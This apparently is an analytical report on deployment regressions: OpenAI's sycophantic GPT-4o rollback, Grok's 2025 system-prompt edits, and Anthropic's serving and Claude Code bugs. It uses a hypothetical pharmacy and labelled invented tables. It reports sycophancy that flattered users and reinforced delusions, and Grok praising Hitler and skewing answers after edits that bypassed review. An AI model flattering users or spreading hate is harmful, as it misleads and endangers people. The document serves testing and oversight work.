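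A prompt change is also a limited remedy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's replies less than changes in post-training (the stages after pretraining). A prompt patch is therefore suitable for reducing harm while a team prepares a better fix.

The rollback restored a model from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them, and that OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, so earlier tests of the March version did not necessarily apply to the new combination of model and prompt.

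An emergency patch can cause problems after the original fault is fixed. Suppose the pharmacy's base model becomes sycophantic, the product team adds an instruction to challenge customers' health decisions, and the vendor later repairs the model. The pharmacy should then test the old and new models with and without the patch, if the old model is still available. The table gives invented results for 100 cases likely to prompt flattery and 100 in which the customer is right or needs reassurance.

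| Configuration | Sycophantic replies | Needlessly harsh replies |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, no patch | 30 | 2 |
| Faulty model, patch | 12 | 5 |
| Repaired model, patch | 2 | 15 |
| Repaired model, no patch | 4 | 3 |

The patch helped the faulty model but makes the repaired one too harsh. Removing it would add two sycophantic replies and eliminate twelve harsh ones. The pharmacy would still need to examine the two new failures, because one might concern warfarin. If the last row had shown 25 sycophantic replies, it would have meant that the vendor's repair had failed and the patch was hiding the fault.

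Removing the patch is an update, so the pharmacy should rerun its whole regression suite. Three groups of cases need particular attention:

- cases that depend on any instruction the patch replaced, because the repaired model may never have run with that instruction;
- long conversations, in which a customer can repeat a mistaken belief until the assistant gives in;
- conversations with stored information about the customer, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

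The team should also record why it added the patch and which test cases justify it. Otherwise, someone who edits the prompt a few weeks later may remove the instruction by accident while the faulty model is still in use.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It would treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to improve its offline and A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer an optional early trial of some updates. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

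A month later, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of replies. In this case automated monitoring detected the problem, an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes do not connect it to sycophancy.

The GPT-5 system card from August 2025 includes a sycophancy test. On fixed conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded random replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These grades measured sycophancy directly in real conversations, which the April ratings had not done. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the training and the tests used similar graders, part of the improvement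 may be limited to the kinds of sycophancy those graders could recognize. The card gives no score at which OpenAI would have blocked the release.

Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal. In the announcement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI wrote that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It then developed tests for two related problems and applied them to the August version in retrospect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that complied with its policies:

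| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Possible delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores do not represent ordinary conversations. The addendum includes no scores for the version before August 15, so the friendlier personality may not have caused the failures. The August scores do show that a model can pass a sycophancy test and still encourage unhealthy dependence or reinforce delusions.

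By May 2026, OpenAI was testing emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in simulated conversations that changed in response to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes these tests but no test named sycophancy. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reviewed replies during online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable ones. It was still investigating why its offline and online results differed.

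A significant regression did not always block a release. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the share of policy-compliant replies fell from 85.7% to 80.6%, and OpenAI relied on an additional safeguard outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users. One part of the system was again compensating for another, so a later change to the safeguard could expose the model's weakness.

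OpenAI has since begun replaying real conversations with new models before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method to track 20 behaviors in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The behaviors include emotional reliance, but sycophancy is not a separate category. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. It highlights results on security boundaries and staying within authorized tasks, but does not specify how much sycophancy would stop a release.

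## Grok in 2025: changes to the system prompt alone

OpenAI's sycophantic model came from new training, but a few lines of text can also change a chatbot's behavior while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, received altered instructions three times in 2025. It replies publicly when users tag @grok in a post. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed two of the incidents on employees and one on a bad update.

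| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | By February 23 | May 14, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time |
| Duration | Brief, exact length unpublished | Several hours | 16 hours |
| Behavior | Ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler |
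| Cause, according to xAI | An employee's unapproved edit | An unauthorized edit that bypassed review | A code update that brought back old instructions |
| Repair | Removed the instruction | Restored the earlier prompt | Took the bot offline, removed the old code and restructured the system |

### Two edits blamed on employees

In February, when users asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X, its displayed reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to a news report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, quotes his view that "the system is working as it should", because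 users could read the prompt. That view is generous, since a reviewer should have caught the line before release.

On May 14, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with comments on South Africa. In one example from *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a user asked about a pitcher's pay and Grok replied about attacks on white farmers without mentioning baseball. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI did not explain them until late the next day. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI said an unauthorized edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement did not include the wording of the edit or explain how the edit got past review.

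The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, and a chatbot's account of events inside its own company is not evidence. But xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an employee made the edit.

On May 15, Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the same edit may have caused this, because it reportedly told Grok to doubt mainstream accounts. The evidence for that wording also came from Grok, and xAI had not confirmed a link.

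### The faulty update in July

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI deliberately changed Grok's published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Late on July 7, a code update added a set of instructions that xAI had already retired. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the retired instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

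*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) attributes the July behavior to "unauthorized changes", but xAI used that description for the May incident and did not blame an employee in its July statement.

After the incident, xAI kept editing the published prompt. It deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on July 9 and added a similar one on July 12, according to dated edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce.

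Removing bad instructions does not always remove their effects. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a meme about its predecessor calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI then added an instruction, which Willison quotes, for Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

The cause of Grok's behavior was also uncertain after the February repair. The Decoder reported that in April tests Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or another hidden control, but different search results could have had the same effect.

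### Why a few lines affect every answer

The application adds the system prompt to every request. If *s* is the system prompt, *x* the user's post and *y* a possible reply, a model with weights θ produces that reply with probability

P_θ(y | s, x)

Editing *s* can change this probability for every *x*, even though θ stays fixed. The effect also depends on *x*. For example, an instruction to match the tone of a conversation makes replies friendly or hostile depending on the posts. According to xAI, such an instruction led Grok in July to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

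The New York Times measured the effect of Grok's prompts by sending 41 political questions through xAI's API with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that when one question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May 16 prompt and named the left with the July 6 prompt.

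By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A test that looked only for the intended shift would have missed the moves to the left.

A prompt can also make a model bolder without making it worse at recognizing harm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave one fixed model prompts with eight different safety priorities, each at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly changed how readily the model refused, and had less effect on how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which supplies these terms, measures that separation as

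d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* is the share of harmless requests refused, and *z* converts each share to a position on a normal curve. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so that d′ is about 2.56. A bolder prompt could lower these rates to 61% and 1.1% and leave d′ almost unchanged. The model would recognize harm as well as before, but would comply with nearly four times as many harmful requests.

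Instructions about style can have particularly large effects. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that, across 17 models, instructions about persona and format deeply changed internal processing, while safety instructions barely changed it. Deeper changes were correlated with larger effects on behavior. This may help explain how instructions about tone could outweigh Grok's other rules. However, the largest model studied had 72 billion parameters, and the results are only indirect evidence about Grok.

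Some models depend on their prompts much more than others. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with system prompts that reinforced safety, encouraged tool use or did neither. The rate of safe tool use ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

These differences lend some support to an objection by Ian Bicking, which Willison quotes. Bicking doubted that a prompt edit alone could explain the July incident, because a similar edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the incident required both the prompt, which triggered it, and Grok's training, which made it possible.

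### Why a test of the bare model finds nothing

A test of the bare model leaves out the production prompt, so if only that prompt has changed, any difference between the old and new runs is random variation. The Times also put its questions to the version of Grok that xAI offers businesses, which runs without the instructions used on X, and got much more neutral answers.

Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents as a reason to monitor APIs. But their log-probability tracking would have missed a change confined to Grok's system prompt on X, because API requests do not include that prompt. Similarly, the pharmacy would miss the effects of a change to its own system prompt if it tested its vendor's model without that prompt.

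A later change to Grok affected its ratings on the web but not through the API. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration from 0 to 100. Around the start of November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About a week later, they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71. Over the same period, the average through the API stayed at 24.8.

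On November 7, Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the update. Another possible explanation is that the website started using Grok 4 Fast, which gave the claim exactly 70 in every API run later that month.

### What the July ablation establishes

To find the cause of the July behavior, xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), identifies three lines:

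- one telling Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one telling it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response";
- one telling it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information from the post.

If removing one line makes Grok reply hatefully to the same posts less often, that line contributed to the hateful replies in that configuration. Such a test is better evidence than reading the prompt and guessing. Willison first suspected the published lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims, but xAI's experiments pointed to different ones.

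However, xAI gave no results in the statement. It did not report how many posts it tested, how often Grok replied with hate speech, how much each line mattered, or whether the lines it added over the July 4 weekend made the behavior worse.

The order of removal matters too. These invented results show how removing one line at a time can miss a cause:

| Instructions in the prompt | Hateful replies to 200 hostile posts |
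|---|---|
| All three lines | 40 |
| Without "not afraid to offend" | 37 |
| Without "reflect that in your response" | 38 |
| Without either of these | 4 |

Either line is enough to cause most of the hateful replies, so removing only one makes little difference. The same problem can affect any line-by-line test, including those Anthropic later ran on the prompt of its coding tool Claude Code. Testing lines in pairs would help, but a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs.

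Even a complete ablation of the prompt would not settle Bicking's objection, because it keeps the model fixed. Testing his explanation would require giving the same prompt and posts to other models.

### Review, publication and monitoring

After the May incident, xAI announced three measures.

| Measure | Unauthorized edit | Harmful edit that someone approved |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review | Prevents it if nobody can bypass the review | Prevents it only if the reviewer foresees the harm |
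| Published prompts | Outsiders may notice it if the published text includes it | Outsiders may notice it, usually after release |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Can detect harmful replies after release | Can detect harmful replies after release |

xAI already had a review process in May, but someone bypassed it. Only mandatory review can prevent an unauthorized edit. For that review to be effective, the software that releases prompts has to reject any version that a second person has not approved, and no single employee should be able to turn that check off. xAI promised "additional checks and measures" but did not describe them.

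The July update changed code, so someone who reviewed only edits to the prompt file might have seen nothing new. To catch such changes, reviewers need to compare the complete instructions the application sends to the model before and after an update.

Even then, a harmful line in the prompt can look safe. Suppose the pharmacy tells its assistant not to repeat information the customer has already given. A customer mentions warfarin when asking about ibuprofen, and the assistant's reply omits both warfarin and the warning about combining the two drugs. A reviewer could easily miss this risk, but the regression suite could reveal it before release.

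None of xAI's three measures includes such a test. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, recommends versioning prompts and regression-testing them. A staged rollout would also limit how many users see bad replies that the tests miss.

Publishing prompts helped outsiders notice the deliberate July edit. The Verge reported it on July 7, and the next morning *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) linked it to complaints about Grok's answers. But outsiders could not have found all the lines that xAI later blamed. Willison reported that the line about not being afraid to offend people never appeared in the history of xAI's public prompt repository. xAI updated the repository by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically with every release.

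Leaks suggest that other companies' published prompts may also be incomplete, though leaked texts are not official records. *Configuration, Not Conscience* compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same releases. The leaked versions were five to eight times as long and gave a larger share of their space to tools.

Monitoring can detect harmful replies no matter who approved the change. But in July, two months after xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring, the faulty update ran for 16 hours. xAI noticed the replies in the morning, but the bot stayed online until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, at least three hours later. Monitoring limits harm only if the staff on duty can quickly turn the bot off or restore an approved version.

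The pharmacy could automatically check that the instructions it sends match the ones it approved. When a prompt passes review and the regression suite, the pharmacy stores a checksum of the prompt's fixed instructions. Before each request, the application recomputes the checksum from the instructions it is about to send. If the two differ, it sends questions about medicines to a pharmacist and alerts the team. This would catch unauthorized edits and old instructions that a code update restored, provided the check runs after all the code that adds instructions and the person making the edit cannot also change the stored checksum.

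## Claude in 2025 and 2026: overlapping changes on different schedules

xAI could look for the cause of Grok's July behavior in a few lines of text. The search is harder when several faults run at once and each affects different users on different dates. Anthropic had this problem twice. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the servers that run its models. In March and April 2026, they were in Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model read, write and run code on a developer's computer.

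Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three server faults:

- Misrouting: from August 5, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
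- Corrupted output: from August 25, a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- Faulty token selection: on August 26, Anthropic released new code for choosing the next token. It exposed a bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration.

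| Model | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Faulty token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix released September 4 | August 25 – September 2 | Possible, never reproduced |
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | None reported | August 25–28 | None reported |
| Haiku 3.5 | None reported | None reported | August 26 – September 4 |
| Opus 3 | None reported | None reported | Probable, until September 12 |

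All three faults were in the serving infrastructure, so version pinning would not have protected customers. A pharmacy that requested the same dated Sonnet 4 model throughout August could have received normal answers on some requests and degraded ones on others.

### Why the reports looked random

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The faults had different symptoms, and their rates differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

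Errors in a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of this if each message were routed independently. But routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one developer could get a series of bad answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing.

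If misrouted answers scored 20 points lower on some test, the average score would have fallen by only 0.16 points at the initial rate of misrouting and by only 3.2 points in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

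Anthropic's public notices were incomplete at first. On September 9, its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults and mentioned continuing reports about Opus 4.1. Neither fault matches the corrupted output that had affected Opus 4.1 in late August, whose cause Anthropic had rolled back on September 2. On September 12, the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second fault.

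### A workaround that hid another bug

The token-selection fault had a longer history. Anthropic's models run across many chips, which compare the probabilities of possible next tokens. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. The most probable token then sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.

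The new code in August 2025 corrected the mismatch, so Anthropic removed the workaround. But the workaround had also masked a different bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

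This is an example of masking, in which one change or fault hides the effect of another. Removing a workaround can expose a fault elsewhere even if every case that led to the workaround passes, so rerunning only those cases is not enough.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the company's models.

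| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 | Released a caching change with a bug that discarded earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 7 | Raised the default effort again | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 10 | Fixed the caching bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
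| April 16 | Released Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to write briefly | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| April 20 | Removed the instruction | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much work the model does on a request. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about this loss but mistakenly considered it acceptable, and made medium effort the default. It told users about the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default.

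The next table shows which of the faults a user of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 could have encountered, assuming users installed each fix on the day it was released.

| Type of user | March 4–25 | March 26 – April 6 | April 7–10 | April 11–15 | April 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long pauses | Effort | Effort | None | None | Brevity |
| Default effort, resumes old sessions | Effort | Effort and caching | Caching | None | Brevity |
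| High effort, no long pauses | None | None | None | None | Brevity |
| High effort, resumes old sessions | None | Caching | Caching | None | Brevity |
| Calls the API directly | None | None | None | None | None |

Only the first two changes overlapped, for twelve days. The brevity instruction came after almost a week with no known fault, and it was the only one of the three that affected Opus 4.7. But to anyone reading all the complaints together, the problem seemed to continue from early March to late April, with constantly changing symptoms.

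Overlapping changes can also make a successful fix look like a failure. A developer who often resumed old sessions would still have found Claude forgetful on April 8, the day after Anthropic restored the higher effort. She might have concluded that effort was not a cause of the problem, although it had been one of two.

Users who had changed their settings provided useful evidence. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), a Microsoft research manager describes two weeks of sloppy work and ignored instructions from Claude Code, even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default effort could not have caused these problems, because the manager had overridden it. The caching bug was active for most or all of that time and could have caused them, but one complaint is not enough to confirm this.

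### How the caching bug worked

A Claude model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation with each one. The conversation normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which lets it see why it made each edit. To make resending cheaper, Anthropic's servers temporarily store the part of the conversation they have already processed (prompt caching). They delete it after a period of inactivity, and the next request costs more because they have to process the whole conversation again.

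According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a user with 900,000 tokens in a conversation. After an hour's break, that user's next message could consume a large part of the usage allowance. Anthropic tried to reduce this cost, and the resulting fault developed as follows:

1. A developer leaves a session idle for more than an hour, and the stored copy expires.
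2. When she returns, Claude Code tells the API to drop the old reasoning from that request. This was intended, because a shorter request costs less to process from scratch.
3. Claude Code should then go back to keeping all new reasoning. Instead, it repeats the instruction with every later request, so the API keeps only the most recent block of reasoning.
4. If the developer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, the program treats it as a new turn. Claude then loses even the reasoning behind the work it is in the middle of.
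5. Because each request removes something from the conversation, it no longer matches the stored copy. The servers process more text from scratch, and the developer uses up her allowance faster.

Suppose Claude writes one block of reasoning in each turn after the break. The table shows which of these new blocks it can see.

| Message after the break | Blocks it should see | Blocks it sees |
|---|---|---|
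| First | None yet | None yet |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

As Claude kept working, it had less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The fifth step probably also explains the complaints about usage limits, which at first seemed unrelated.

### Why reviews, tests and internal use missed it

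The change passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and internal use at Anthropic. The bug was hard to catch partly because it involved three systems: Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning feature. A reviewer who saw only the changed code might not have known what the repeated instruction would do elsewhere.

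The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause, which automated tests rarely include because developers want them to finish quickly. Even a test that simulated the pause would have passed if it stopped after one message, because dropping the old reasoning at that point was intended.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One tested message queuing on Anthropic's servers and ran only for staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Many employees were already using a different version of the program to try out new features. Even when Anthropic tested the public version, the display change hid the bug. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic did not publish what share of customers' sessions had the bug.

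Internal use therefore tested a different configuration from the one customers had. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if its staff tried out the assistant with a newer system prompt than the one on its website.

A more direct test could move the program's clock forward by 61 minutes, send four messages and inspect the requests, without grading any of Claude's answers. Only the first request should contain an instruction for the API to drop old reasoning. The result doesn't depend on random variation in the model's text, so one failure would show a fault. The team would need to repeat the test with each current experiment switched on and off, in case one masks the bug.

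Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an automated reviewer that the company runs on nearly every proposed code change. After finding the cause, Anthropic gave the reviewer the faulty change again. It found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case that Anthropic chose because it already knew about the bug, and it doesn't show how often the reviewer would flag harmless changes.

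### The instruction that passed weeks of testing

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. After several weeks of internal testing showed no regression on the evaluations it had chosen, Anthropic released the instruction together with the model.

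During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did. If *P* is the whole prompt and *S* is the score on an evaluation, the effect of removing line *i* is

Δᵢ = S(P without line *i*) − S(P)

A positive value means the model does better without the line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit in its next release.

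Running the original evaluations for more weeks would probably not have found this loss, because they did not reveal it. A suite of short programming tasks, for example, might never require the longer explanations that the instruction discouraged. A suite also needs enough tasks. If 12% of tasks change result between two versions, about 800 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points.

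The evidence against the instruction is reasonably good but incomplete. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, publish its size or margin of error, or say whether 3% meant percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some apparent losses by chance. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models. Removing the line was also an easy precaution.

Anthropic added that the instruction had caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing a line from the finished prompt is a good way to find such a combination because the other new lines are still there, while adding the line to the old prompt could show no effect. But a one-line ablation measures the line's effect only within the current prompt, so the team has to repeat it when the rest of the prompt changes.

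The method is expensive because a 50-line prompt, two models and 800 tasks require 80,000 attempts, plus 1,600 with the full prompt for comparison. The pharmacy could save money by first removing groups of related lines, such as everything about length, and then testing individual lines only in groups that made a difference. It could still miss two lines in the same group whose effects cancel out.

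One Reddit user claimed that brevity wording remained in the prompt after April 20 and wrote a script to counteract it. The reported improvement, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, is weak evidence because the script also made Claude recheck its sources, and that alone could have improved the output.

### The same problem in another coding agent

Programs like Claude Code are often called harnesses. A harness gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its conversation history. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of the open-source harness Qwen Code with the same model to measure the effect of harness updates alone. The model attempted 50 software repairs twice with each release.

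The share of successful repairs ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute these differences to the updates, but chance could explain much of the range. Two runs of the same release had different outcomes on 12.3% of the tasks. With that much variation, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 percentage points.

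The increase in token use is clearer. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task, while the latest used nearly 668,000. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's version and still repaired 26% of the faults. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the model received results from tools. Both changes passed every automated check because none of them measured how the agent behaved.

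Changes to context management, which controls what parts of the conversation the model receives, were among the changes most often associated with lower quality. The caching bug in Claude Code was in the same kind of component. The association could have other causes, since a release usually contains several changes, but it is a reason to test this component carefully.

Harnesses also change often. The five projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Harnesses often update themselves, so a user may blame the model for a change in the harness. Willison (2026) concluded that the problems behind the complaints about Claude Code were real but that the models had not caused them.

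### What an outside analysis could establish

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately. She linked this to a reduction in the model's reasoning. According to Nolan, Cherny replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning but had not reduced it.

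Cherny's objection is serious for her estimates of reasoning, because an outsider's measurements can fall when a program stops showing part of its reasoning, even if the model reasons as much as before. It has less force against her counts of file reads and edits, which do not depend on how the program displays reasoning.

InfoQ considers Laurenzo's findings a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match only partly. According to Nolan, the shift Laurenzo found began in late February, before the first of the three changes. An earlier update may explain this. When Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in early February, it also began letting the model decide how much to reason about each task, but neither account establishes whether this contributed.

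### Anthropic's remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems. If those evaluations called the API directly, they could not have detected the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code and related products. The company's new measures deal more directly with the harness.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
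| More staff use the exact public build | Caching | The display change hid the bug in most public command-line sessions too |
| The automated reviewer can see related code | Caching | Anthropic's reported test covered one known bug |
| Broad evaluations on every model after each prompt change, with line-by-line ablation | Brevity | They find only losses that the evaluations measure |
| Instructions for one model apply only to that model | Brevity | Opus 4.7 would still have received the length limit |
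| Longer trials and gradual release | Effort, brevity | Small losses are hard to see among few users |

The fourth measure would have kept an instruction meant to correct a tendency of Opus 4.7 from reaching users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. None of the measures determines how much quality to give up for speed, which was the question behind the effort change.

The case for testing behavior is stronger now that people write less of the code. By October 2026, Claude was writing about 90% of the code for Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and the team said nobody had a complete picture of it. Reviewers who know only parts of a program are likely to miss faults that involve several parts.

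### What users criticized

Much of the anger was about communication. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely responsible. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several canceled their subscriptions. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the technology executive Rajesh Jethwa welcomes the company's detailed explanation but argues that developers most need to be told about an incident while it is happening, even before anyone knows the cause.

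Anthropic disputed that it had lacked transparency. It had announced the effort change inside the program and in its changelog. But users who read that the default effort is now medium still don't know how much worse their results may become. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results and then changed the system prompt without telling users.

Others suspected that Anthropic had deliberately reduced quality to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied any connection between the effort change and a computing shortage, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The evidence for a deliberate reduction is weak. Lower effort and shorter requests do save computing power, and Anthropic openly wanted to reduce token use. But the caching bug made the servers process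 more text from scratch, which would be an odd result of a secret plan to save computing power.

### What carries over to safety

Both incidents were mainly failures of quality. Anthropic's two accounts describe forgetfulness, garbled text and worse code, and mention no increase in harmful answers or failed refusals. But they give no safety measurements for the affected configurations, so they are not evidence that safety stayed the same.

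Some critics did claim a security problem. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. These figures compare two models, so they do not measure the effect of the changes to Claude Code. The head of another security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That number combines defects, security issues and task completion, so it does not show how much of the drop concerned security.

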